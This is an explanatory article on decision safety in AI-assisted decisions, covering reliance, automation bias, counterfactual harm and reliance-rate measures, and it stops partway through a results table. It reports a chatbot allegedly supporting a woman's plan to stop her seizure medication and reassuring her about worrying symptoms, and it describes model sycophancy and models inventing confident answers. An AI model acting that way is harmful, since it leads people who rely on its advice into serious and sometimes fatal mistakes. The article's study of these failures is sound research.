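# Decision safety: making AI-assisted decisions safer for the people who rely on them

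## What decision safety means

Decision safety is how well a decision process that includes advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system avoids harming the people who depend on the decision. It applies to professionals who use software to support their judgement, such as a doctor with a diagnostic tool or a recruiter with a scoring system, and to members of the public who ask a chatbot what to do. It covers the whole process, from the question to the consequence, so the AI's accuracy is only one part. Most of the evidence comes from research on automation, advice-taking and clinical decision support.

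A recent case shows the parts of decision safety. In January 2026 Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman in Seattle with severe epilepsy, asked ChatGPT whether lowering the dose of her seizure medicine might help her language abilities before job interviews. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Helped Woman Quit Seizure Medication in 25 Days*, which relays New York Times reporting, says that the chatbot first suggested consulting a physician but later supported going ahead without one. The conversation led to a plan to cut her dose from 400 milligrams a day to zero within weeks. When she described confusion, difficulty reading and lapses of awareness, some replies reassured her. She died, and the medical examiner attributed the death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her neurologist said he would not have advised her to stop the drug. Her parents are suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and their claims are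 still allegations. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said she had used an older model, GPT-4o, which it removed from the consumer app in February 2026.

Accuracy is whether the advice was right, reliance is whether the person followed it, and outcome is what happened to the person who bore the result. Often, one is bad when another is not. On the family's account, all three were bad in Wan's case. If she had read the same replies and then called her neurologist, the advice would have been just as wrong but might have hurt nobody.

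The decision process can also go wrong when the AI's answer is accurate. In Digital Trends' *My friend has cancer. I saw her ask ChatGPT for medical advice*, a journalist describes a 24-year-old friend in treatment for breast cancer who sent the chatbot a picture of a painkiller and wanted to know whether she could take two. She wrote in Hindi, which is not her native language, and mistakenly asked whether she could take "both medicines". The chatbot then included a different drug from an earlier conversation. The journalist still judged its advice accurate: one tablet, and two only if a doctor recommended it. The friend took painkillers, felt much worse and ended up at a clinic. This one anecdote does not establish that the tablets made her ill, but it does show a mistake in the question that scoring the answer would not have revealed.

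Researchers have drawn the same distinction more formally. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) argues that the literature often conflates how people rely on AI with how good their decisions are, although accepting wrong advice and overriding right advice affect a decision differently. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) identify conditions under which a less accurate AI leads to more accurate human decisions. If the AI's confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones well enough, people know when to ignore it, which can improve their decisions more than a few extra points of AI accuracy would. Their behavioural experiment confirmed that better confidence signals improved people's decisions.

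### A term without an agreed definition

The phrase "decision safety" is rare and has no settled technical meaning. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use it in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, an audit of clinical AI systems, and report that the systems rank differently on diagnostic accuracy than on decision safety. They do not define the phrase, and the decisions they rate are the AI's own recommendations, with no doctor choosing whether to adopt them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses the similar phrase "safety decisions" to mean decisions about whether an AI system is itself safe enough to use.

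In the working definition given at the start, an AI-assisted decision is one in which an AI gives advice and a person makes, or is supposed to make, the final choice. That person is the decision-maker, and the affected person is whoever bears the result. Wan was both. In hiring or in hospital, they are usually different people, and the affected person may never learn that an AI gave advice.

Decision safety concerns the process of making a decision because requiring human oversight is not enough. A human reviewer who approves every recommendation protects nobody. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* argues that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act call for oversight without examining how AI shapes the overseer's judgement. This is slightly unfair to Article 14,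 which does mention the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, but the basic complaint holds.

### How far "safety" should stretch

There is a reasonable case against using the word "safety" here. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the word has undergone what the psychologist Nick Haslam called concept creep, in which words related to harm gradually take on broader meanings. Their baseline is the definition from safety science, the engineering tradition behind industrial standards for electronic control systems. By that definition, a system is safe when it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of a harm, and how much risk is acceptable is a value judgement that varies by industry. Writers on AI have since extended the word to new kinds of concern,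 such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder harms, such as diminished emotional wellbeing.

Fearnley and Habli decline to call this wider concept of safety progress or regress, but they list its drawbacks. They quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration of the 2023 AI summit had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Such a broad scope makes it hard to set priorities. Companies can also present general improvements in a model as safety advances, which is known as safetywashing. But the wider concept includes harms that the old assessments left out, and it requires developers to specify which harms they claim to have addressed.

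Decision safety is especially open to this objection because people ask chatbots about everything, and almost any decision can turn out badly. Under a loose reading, a disappointing holiday would count as a safety incident. The narrower sense would usefully require a minimum level of severity, hazards named in advance, and an explicit judgement about how much risk is tolerable. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) took this approach, defining four specific clinical hazards in its assessment of the AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection).

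The narrower sense of safety, which covers only injury to health, property or the environment, would exclude the harm to an applicant who is ruled out for a job by a biased score. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) defines safety as the reduction of both risk, where the probabilities of harmful outcomes are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. This definition excludes unwanted events of low severity, but it applies in any domain and to any kind of harm. It seems better suited to decisions, provided that whoever designs the process says beforehand which harms they mean.

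### Reliance and trust

Reliance is acting on AI advice, a behaviour that others can observe. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help in an uncertain situation, and researchers usually have to ask people about it. Trust and reliance often occur together, but a nurse may distrust a system that hospital rules require her to follow, and a tired user may accept an answer he half doubts because checking it would take an hour. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn that trust scores do not measure whether people rely on AI appropriately.

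In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) showed 260 participants job applicants with scores that supposedly came from an algorithm. One group saw scores with a built-in racial bias. About 60% of that group did not notice the bias, even when the researchers asked about it directly. Yet the group as a whole changed more of the scores than the participants who saw unbiased ones. They also rated this algorithm lower, but their attitude to algorithms in general did not fall. A questionnaire about algorithms in general would therefore not have shown that the biased scores affected their decisions.

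For a single piece of advice that is either right or wrong, there are four possibilities.

| | The person accepts the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct reliance on the AI | Underreliance |
| The advice is wrong | Overreliance | Correct reliance on oneself |

Overreliance can also mean delegating a decision that the AI should not make, even if the answer happens to be right. The table does not cover this second meaning. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) includes both meanings and describes overreliance as typically unintentional.

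Appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. If an AI is right in 95 cases out of 100, a decision-maker who accepts all its advice will make 95 correct decisions without telling right advice from wrong. When the AI meets a kind of case it handles badly, she will accept its mistakes too. Some researchers define the term less strictly. Raees and Papangelis found that the constructs were still fragmented across studies, and 20 of their 22 experiments used novices, so the definitions are based largely on people who were not doing their own jobs.

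Automation bias is a related idea with a longer history. In the standard definition, by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, it means using automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a pharmacist dispenses the dose the software proposes although the patient's chart rules it out. An omission error is failing to act because no advice came, as when a pharmacist does not check for a dangerous combination of drugs because the software raised no alarm. Omission errors are easy to forget when designing a study because there is no recommendation to accept or reject, so they would not appear in a log of accepted and rejected advice.

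### From cockpits to chatbots

These problems predate chatbots. Automation bias came to be recognised through studies in aviation and healthcare, where people had long worked with automated aids. In 1997 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described two opposite failures. Misuse, now called overreliance, is relying on automation too much, as when a crew stops watching its instruments because the autopilot is on. Disuse, now called underreliance, is relying on it too little, as when a plant operator switches off an alarm after repeated false alarms and then misses a real emergency.

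In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See published an influential account of trust in automation. They wanted to design automation that people would rely on appropriately, which is different from making people trust it more. Trust guides people's intention to rely on automation, but workload, time pressure and the wish to avoid risk also affect what they do.

Psychologists had meanwhile been studying how people take advice from one another. In their standard setup, a "judge" receives a recommendation from an "advisor" and then decides. When experiments on AI-assisted decisions multiplied around 2020, researchers gave the AI the advisor's role. The systems they tested mostly predicted a single label, so it was fairly clear what accepting the advice meant.

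Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not fit this arrangement. Their answers are open-ended, so a model asked to choose between two options may argue for both, or recommend one with reasons that support the other. Ibrahim and colleagues ask what reliance would mean for a user who accepts the argument but rejects the recommendation. A model's advice also spans a conversation. The first reply about Wan's medicine might have passed a test, since the early replies reportedly suggested seeing a physician.

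Older decision aids gave a score or sounded an alarm, while a chatbot writes fluent prose in the assured tone of an expert, whether the content is sound or invented. Models also tend towards sycophancy, agreeing with what the user already believes or wants, which is most dangerous when the user is hoping for a particular answer.

Chatbots also cover a wider range of subjects and users than autopilots do. A chatbot can discuss epilepsy, tenancy law and a failing marriage in one conversation, and competence in one subject can give a false impression of competence in the next. Some of these subjects have no agreed standard for a right answer. Pilots train on their automation before they carry passengers, but anyone can use a chatbot without training, and someone using one at home often has no colleague to catch a mistake.

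Better models can reduce the number of wrong decisions even if users catch a smaller share of the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues think better models won't make the problem go away, because errors become harder to spot as outputs become more convincing. This is a good point, but it shows only that the gain in accuracy overstates the gain in safety. Suppose an older model is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and its users catch five of the errors, while a newer one is wrong in two and its users catch neither. The model's errors fall by 80%, while wrong decisions fall by 60%, from five to two. If people respond to the better model by bringing it riskier questions, even that gain in safety could disappear.

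### Counting the incidents

Ibrahim and colleagues concede that there is little evidence on how often overreliance on language models harms people, and that the known harms are often isolated cases. They attribute this partly to a lack of good measures, and argue that measuring and reducing overreliance should become central to research on language models. The lack of evidence is a reasonable argument for measuring overreliance, but it doesn't show that the problem is large.

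They tried to count cases of overreliance themselves, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They gave three language models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) the title and description of 1,339 incidents with identical instructions, and counted an incident as overreliance only if all three models classified it that way. This gave 147 incidents, or 11%, from 2015 to 2025. The count covers all kinds of AI, not just language models. The yearly number rose as AI spread, while overreliance made up what they call a sustained share of reported incidents.

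To check these labels, one author coded 100 incidents by hand without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the models on 78. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.53, conventionally considered "moderate". The appendix also contains a discrepancy. The sample supposedly held 50 incidents that the models had labelled as overreliance and 50 that they had not, but the results table puts the models' positive rate at 37% instead of the 50% this split implies.

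Taken at face value, the published scores imply that the human coder rejected 11 of the 37 incidents the models had flagged and found overreliance in 11 of the 63 they had not flagged. The second figure matters more because the models left nearly 1,200 incidents unflagged. If they missed overreliance at a similar rate across the whole database, the true count would be roughly double the published 147. A single coder and a sample of uncertain make-up cannot support that estimate or much confidence in the published count. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend using the labels only to describe trends.

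The larger problem, which even perfect labels wouldn't fix, is that the database holds only what somebody noticed and reported. It doesn't show how many people took bad advice in private, or how many took good advice and were better off. A rising count with a steady share is what one would expect if people simply reported more AI incidents of every kind.

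## Defining a harmful decision and measuring reliance

Whoever designs a decision process has to write down what the decision is and what would count as getting it wrong before there is any harm to report. Six questions cover most of this. The table lists answers for an invented case in which a family doctor photographs a mole and gets an AI's advice on whether to send the patient to a skin cancer clinic.

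| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | The doctor, after seeing the AI's recommendation |
| Who bears the result? | The patient |
| What are the options? | Refer the patient or send them home |
| What does each error cost? | A needless referral costs a frightening fortnight and a clinic appointment. A missed melanoma can cost a life |
| Can anyone undo it? | The clinic can cancel a referral. A missed melanoma is recoverable only if the patient comes back in time |
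| What happens if nobody acts? | The mole stays, and if it is a melanoma it keeps growing |

The last question is the easiest to skip. Doing nothing is the dangerous option for the patient with the mole, so an AI that declined to advise would leave that patient at risk. Bowen Wan, if she had received no advice and done nothing, would have stayed on her seizure medicine.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more formal list of what a decision task needs: a fact on which the result depends (such as whether a patient has melanoma), a process that generates the cases, a set of possible actions, the information the decision-maker sees, and a scoring rule that says how good each action is given the fact. The list does not separately include the affected person or whether anyone can undo the decision, so the scoring rule has to account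 for both.

Experiments can easily leave out the interests of the people a decision affects. To illustrate their method, Guo and colleagues imagine an experiment in which 200 people predict whether criminal defendants will be arrested again, earning 50 cents for each correct answer. Under that rule, wrongly predicting an arrest costs a participant the same as failing to predict one, and the defendant's interests don't count. This is fine for studying how people use advice, but a good score would not show that a bail process is safe.

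### Counterfactual harm

On the most widely accepted account of harm, an act harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, apply this to AI-assisted decisions. For a single case with one right answer, their definition amounts to:

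counterfactual harm = max{0, (right alone) − (right with the AI)}

Each bracket is 1 if the person's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The harm is therefore 1 only when the person would have been right alone and is wrong with the AI. If the person would have been wrong either way, the harm is 0 because the bad advice changed nothing. The average harm over many cases is the share of decisions that the AI made worse.

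Comparing accuracy with and without the AI is not enough to find this share. Suppose doctors get 70 of 100 cases right on their own and 80 with the AI. That improvement could mean that the AI corrected ten mistakes and caused none, or that it corrected all 30 of the doctors' mistakes and caused 20 new ones.

Reliance is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same doctor deciding the same case both with and without AI advice under otherwise identical conditions. More data will not solve this without an assumption about how people behave.

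The definition also leaves open which of the two decisions to observe. Jonathan Richens and colleagues, who defined counterfactual harm for machine learning in 2022, start from the decision made with the AI and ask what would have happened without it. Straitouri and colleagues start from the decision the person made alone and ask what the AI would have changed. Both approaches give the same average harm over the same cases, but the first requires putting the system into use before measuring its harm, which may hurt people.

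### When the AI narrows the options

Straitouri and colleagues study systems that give the decision-maker a short list of possible answers, known as a prediction set, and require them to choose from it. Google has built a tool for skin conditions that offers this kind of support. A short list can remove tempting wrong answers, and the user doesn't have to judge when to trust the AI. But if the right answer is missing from the list, even a person who knows it cannot give it.

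The designer controls the length of the list with a threshold between 0 and 1. The AI scores every possible answer and always lists the top-scoring one. It also lists any other answer whose score is at least 1 minus the threshold. At 0 the list holds a single answer, and at 1 it holds all of them, so the person is in effect working alone.

To estimate harm before anyone uses the system, Straitouri and colleagues assume that shortening the list of options never turns a right answer into a wrong one, provided the right answer is still on it. The system can then do harm only by leaving the right answer off. Researchers can count these cases by checking how many of the correct answers people gave alone the list would have excluded.

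The assumption is natural, but nobody can verify it for an individual. A doctor who would have recognised a rash from sixteen possibilities could conceivably hesitate when a shorter list puts the right diagnosis beside its one close lookalike. A weaker assumption is that people do at least as well on average with the shorter list. Researchers can test this assumption by experiment, but with it they can calculate only a range for the harm. The lower end is the same count as before, and the upper end adds every case in which the person chose wrongly when working alone but the right answer was on the list. Straitouri and colleagues found that the range was often wide.

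The designer can then set a limit, such as one worsened decision in 100, and use past cases to find thresholds that keep the expected harm below it. The method adds a safety margin for small samples. With 99 past cases, a limit of 1% rules out any threshold that would have worsened even one of those decisions.

They tested this on noisy versions of 1,200 photographs, which people had to sort into 16 categories. One dataset held 32,431 answers from 145 people working alone, and a statistical model estimated how accurate they would have been with the lists. At the noise level in the main results, people alone were right about 77% of the time, while the five AI classifiers ranged from 69% to 85%. Every threshold below 1 caused some harm, and the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy caused more than a 1% limit would allow. A second dataset, with 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who had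 actually used the lists, showed the same trade-off between accuracy and counterfactual harm.

The evidence comes from one set of noisy photographs, and Straitouri and colleagues say that others should test the trade-off in real applications such as medical diagnosis. The trade-off also depends partly on forcing people to choose from the list. A doctor who could overrule the list would avoid some of the harm but might also lose some of the benefit.

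Counterfactual harm is a poor target on its own, because a system that does nothing causes none. Somebody has to weigh the decisions a system makes worse against those it improves. Straitouri and colleagues also treat all wrong answers as equally bad and limit only the average harm, so a system could stay within the limit while most of the harm falls on one group of patients.

### Two rates of reliance

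Most AI advisers leave people free to disagree, so the harm depends on what people do when they disagree with the AI. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) measure this by having people answer, see the advice, and then answer again. Without the first answer, a researcher cannot tell whether someone followed the AI or had already reached the same conclusion, and so cannot tell whether the AI misled them or they would have made the mistake anyway.

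They set aside the cases in which the first answer matches the advice, and calculate two rates from the rest:

AI-reliance rate = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

Self-reliance rate = refusals of wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Schemmer and colleagues call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who accepts all of the AI's advice scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and someone who ignores all of it scores the reverse. A person who tosses a coin at each disagreement averages 50% on both. The two rates add up to 100% for anyone who follows the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong, so a sum clearly above 100% is a sign that the person can tell the difference.

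Reporting both rates matters because a design change can raise one and lower the other, and reporting only the rate that rose would make the design look like a clear success. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had a higher AI-reliance rate than people who saw feature-based explanations, but a lower self-reliance rate than people who saw no explanation. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* reports the opposite pattern from an image classification experiment with 126 participants, in which explanations shown with confidence scores raised self-reliance and lowered AI reliance.

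Schemmer and colleagues point out that judging AI advice case by case makes sense only if the AI's errors follow a pattern people can detect. If the errors are random, the most accurate policy is to follow whichever is better on average, the person or the AI. A low self-reliance rate may then mean that users had no way to tell wrong advice from right, which is not their fault.

Asking for a first answer is also open to reasonable objections. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* notes that many real decisions have no such step, and that people may become anchored to their first guess. If the finished product shows the advice immediately, an experiment that asks people to answer first tests a different process. The two rates still help show what the advice changes, but they may not predict how people will behave when they use the product.

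### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose the family doctor judges 100 moles, deciding only whether to refer each patient. She and the AI are both right in 60 cases. Only the AI is right in 20, only the doctor is right in 10, and neither is right in the other 10. She accepts the AI's advice in 16 of the 20 cases where only the AI is right, and rejects it in 4 of the 10 where only she is right. When she and the AI agree, she keeps her answer.

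| | Cases | Doctor right alone | Doctor right with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Neither right | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 80 |

Her accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. Her AI-reliance rate is 80% and her self-reliance rate is 40%, which add up to more than 100%, so she can tell right advice from wrong to some extent. But six decisions she would have got right without the advice are now wrong, so the counterfactual harm is 6%.

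Whether the AI helps overall depends on how much harm each worsened decision does compared with the benefit of each correction. If the two are equal, the AI produces a net gain of 10. If the harm is five times as large, the result is 16 minus 30, a net loss of 14. The break-even ratio is about 2.7 to 1. At five to one, the doctor would need to resist wrong advice in at least seven of the ten cases, instead of four, for the AI to produce a net gain.

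Whether a ratio of five to one is appropriate depends on the kinds of errors the AI corrects and causes. If its 16 corrections spare patients needless referrals but its six new errors are missed melanomas, five to one is probably too low. If it catches 16 melanomas but causes six needless referrals, the trade is excellent. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so the designer first needs to write down how much harm each kind of error does.

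How much harm an error does seems a better basis for its weight than who caused it. Some people would give the six patients extra weight even if all the errors were equally harmful. Straitouri and colleagues begin from "first, do no harm", and a patient whose doctor would have been right without the AI does have a particular grievance. But the 16 patients who gained matter just as much, and before the appointment no patient knows which group they will fall into. If all the errors are equally harmful, each patient would sensibly prefer a 20% chance of a wrong decision to a 30% chance.

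### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

The two reliance rates show what the doctor did with the advice, but not how much better she could have done. Guo and colleagues add a measure of this, partly to resolve a contradiction in earlier research. In many experiments, people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed it more often. Yet researchers who count the mistakes find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people should have followed it less.

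How often someone follows the AI is separate from whether they follow it in the right cases. Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as how often she goes with the AI when the two disagree, and they say she over-relies if this level is higher than the one that would give the best results. Under the usual meaning of overreliance, accepting a single piece of wrong advice is enough.

Their method starts with a baseline, the score from always following the better of the two, person or AI. For the moles, this is the AI's score of 80. The method then sets a benchmark, the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses the information as well as possible to choose between the two answers. If the information were good enough to choose correctly every time, the benchmark would be 90, because neither the doctor nor the AI is right in the last ten cases. Combining the two could therefore add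 at most ten right decisions to the baseline, but the doctor scored 80, so she gained none of them.

The doctor and the AI disagreed in 30 cases, and she followed it in 22 of them (16 times correctly and 6 times wrongly). An ideal decision-maker would have followed it only in the 20 cases where it was right, for a score of 90. If the ideal decision-maker also had to follow the AI 22 times, she would accept all 20 pieces of right advice and only two pieces of wrong advice, for a score of 88. Guo and colleagues call the drop from 90 to 88 reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The drop from 88 to the doctor's actual 80 is discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

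So reliance loss accounts for two of the ten missed decisions and discrimination loss for eight. This doctor needs a way to recognise which recommendations are wrong. Telling her to be more sceptical of the AI in general would do little good.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to three published experiments. In one, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations didn't improve their performance further, and Bansal's team suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo's team confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal. But this reduced their performance very little, and most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

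In another experiment, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by also consulting the human. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to showing whether people and AI do better together. Researchers planning such a test could check beforehand how much the human's judgment could add to the AI's.

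In the third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's assessment at once, while others gave their own answer first. Answering first brought people's reliance on the AI closer to the ideal level, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

The framework treats every decision as a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, so it does not fit a doctor who settles on a dose halfway between the two. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every case is unique, and a method fitted and evaluated on the same cases will overstate how well the ideal decision-maker performs. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate upper and lower estimates. They also concede that a change meant to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

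### Why agreement and trust scores mislead

Companies can easily measure how often users agree with an AI, but this is a poor measure of safety. The doctor's final answer matches the AI's in 92 of the 100 cases, including 70 in which she had reached the same answer before seeing its advice. The ideal decision-maker who follows the AI 22 times also agrees with it in 92 cases, and switches in the same share of disagreements as the doctor. Yet the AI makes six of the doctor's decisions worse and only two of the ideal decision-maker's.

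Even knowing the AI's accuracy does not fix this. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* gives the example of an AI that is right in seven cases out of ten and a person who accepts seven of its recommendations. She gets all ten decisions right if she accepts the seven correct recommendations, but only four if the ones she accepts include all three wrong ones.

Final accuracy has a different weakness. It can rise simply because people accept more advice, and so can scores that combine how people handle right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%). The analysis found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

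Questionnaires are a less direct measure of what people decide. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more inclined to trust and rely on the AI followed its advice more often, but their answers explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. A better questionnaire might predict more closely how often people follow advice, but that wouldn't show whether the advice was right.

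Raees and Papangelis selected 22 experiments from 729 search results and counted which measures each one used. Accuracy was the most common, appearing in 16. Ten experiments used the AI-reliance rate, nine used the self-reliance rate, eight reported agreement rates, and eight reported how often people switched to the AI's answer.

They sorted the experiments by three views of appropriate reliance. Ten used the "traditional" view, which compares the AI's advice with the person's final decision. Another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, whose view also takes into account the person's answer before seeing the advice. The last two used a "dominance" view, which judges reliance by whether the AI's influence made the person's decision better or worse.

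The choice of definition can greatly change the overreliance rate. On the traditional view, the doctor with the moles had a rate of 80%, because she accepted wrong advice in 16 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong. In ten of those 16, she would have been wrong anyway. Schemmer and colleagues would count only the other ten cases, in which she was right at first. She accepted the AI's wrong answer in six of them, which gives 60%. A formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review divides the same six errors by all 30 disagreements, which gives 20%. An overreliance rate is close to meaningless without its formula, and comparing rates from different experiments is risky.

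Raees and Papangelis call for common measures. They also found that seven of the 22 experiments simulated the AI instead of using a real one, and that researchers have mostly studied single interactions. Few have followed people long enough to see whether they become more or less careful.

### Decisions with no right answer

All of these measures require a known right answer. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have mostly developed them for classification tasks, which have such an answer, and have barely explored what to measure when a generative AI's output has no fixed standard of correctness.

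Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot whether to leave her job. Most of the six questions still have answers. She decides, and she and her family bear the result. She could stay, resign, cut her hours or look for another post first. If she resigns, she might not be able to get her old job back, and if she does nothing, she stays. But nobody else can say how much she values a calmer life compared with a higher salary, so there is no agreed scoring rule.

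*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies personal and moral advice of this kind, and how people choose between AI advisers whose recommendations and values match their own in different ways. It cites earlier findings that AI advice can sway moral judgements even when it is inconsistent, and that people may examine the reasoning less closely when they agree with the conclusion. The nurse's satisfaction with the advice is therefore weak evidence that the advice was good.

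The factual parts of her decision do have right answers, such as how much notice she must give, how long her savings would last, and whether she would lose any pension rights. These are the best place to start, because researchers can measure counterfactual harm and both reliance rates on them. A mistake about her savings could do as much damage as bad advice on the main question.

For the main question, researchers can measure how far the advice moved her. She could rate her inclination to leave from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. If she starts at 40, the chatbot's advice amounts to 90 and she ends at 65, she has moved half of the way to the chatbot's position. Researchers who study advice-taking call this proportion the weight of advice. It measures how much the chatbot influenced her, whether for good or bad.

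A separate test of the chatbot would help interpret that number. Researchers could give it the same facts twice, once from a user who sounds eager to leave and once from one who sounds eager to stay. If the recommendation changes with the tone, the chatbot is mostly reflecting the user's mood, and a high weight of advice is concerning whichever choice is better. The nurse could also write down her priorities beforehand and later check whether her choice fits them. A mismatch would not prove that the advice was bad, since a good conversation can change what someone wants.

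Asking her a year later whether she regrets the decision is worthwhile but unreliable, because she will never see how the other choice would have turned out and people tend to justify what they have done. A stronger test would randomly offer the chatbot to some people facing this decision and not to others, then compare their finances and wellbeing after a year. This would show whether access to the advice helped people on average, but not whether this nurse should have stayed.

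## How relying on AI advice goes wrong

The two reliance rates measure how often people accept wrong advice or refuse right advice, but not why. A doctor who sends a patient home on an AI's wrong advice may have believed it. She may have mistaken the AI's agreement for a second opinion. Or she may have disagreed but followed the advice anyway, because her hospital would blame her for overruling it. These failures need different remedies, so a designer has to tell them apart.

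### Accepting wrong advice

The simplest failure is adopting an AI's answer without examining it. Shaw and Nave (2026) call this "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They distinguish it from ordinary delegation, such as using a calculator, where people hand over one step but keep thinking about the problem.

The experiments used seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

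In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short rationale. People with access opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Futurism reported these rates for an experiment "involving 359 participants", but that total includes the 121 people who worked without the chatbot.

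Wrong advice did a lot of harm, but less than the 79.8% suggests, because many people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer on their own. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one, including puzzles on which they never opened the chat. Access to a chatbot set to give wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. If the chatbot made no difference when people didn't open it, wrong advice led to roughly 27 more wrong answers for every 100 puzzles on which they consulted it.

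"Surrender" may be too strong a word for some of this behavior. Participants had no reason to suspect that the researchers had rigged half of the chatbot's answers, and nobody told them when they were wrong. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. Across right and wrong advice combined, people with the chatbot were about 51% accurate, compared with 46% for people without it. But their confidence rose from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, about twice as much as their accuracy, and it did not reliably fall among people who had received more wrong answers.

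Evidence from medicine, a very different setting from puzzles, points in the same direction. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses even when the model was wrong. The article gives no effect size, so readers can't tell from it whether doctors resist wrong advice better than the puzzle-solvers did.

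People can catch more errors when they have a reason to look. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. That group rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they saw, compared with 20.0% in the other group, but still accepted more than half of it. The experiment combined pay with feedback, so it cannot show which helped.

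A designer can look for this failure by planting wrong advice in test cases and comparing how often people accept it with how often they accept correct advice. If the two rates are close, people are mostly not checking. Shaw and Nave also expect shorter justifications and high confidence in wrong answers, which a designer could look for when people have to explain their decisions in writing.

### Losing the willingness to say "I don't know"

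People who don't know enough to decide can usually decline to answer, ask for another test or refer the case to someone else. A chatbot that always gives an answer makes it easy to skip these options. This can lead to premature closure, which means committing to a conclusion before having enough information.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions so that the AI would invent answers. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

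In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The live AI failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. In the repeat, the rates were 44% and 3%.

In later experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows one of these experiments, which had 843 participants. Those playing for money saw a reminder with every question. The percentage of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two columns.

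| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money | 2% | 11% | 87% |
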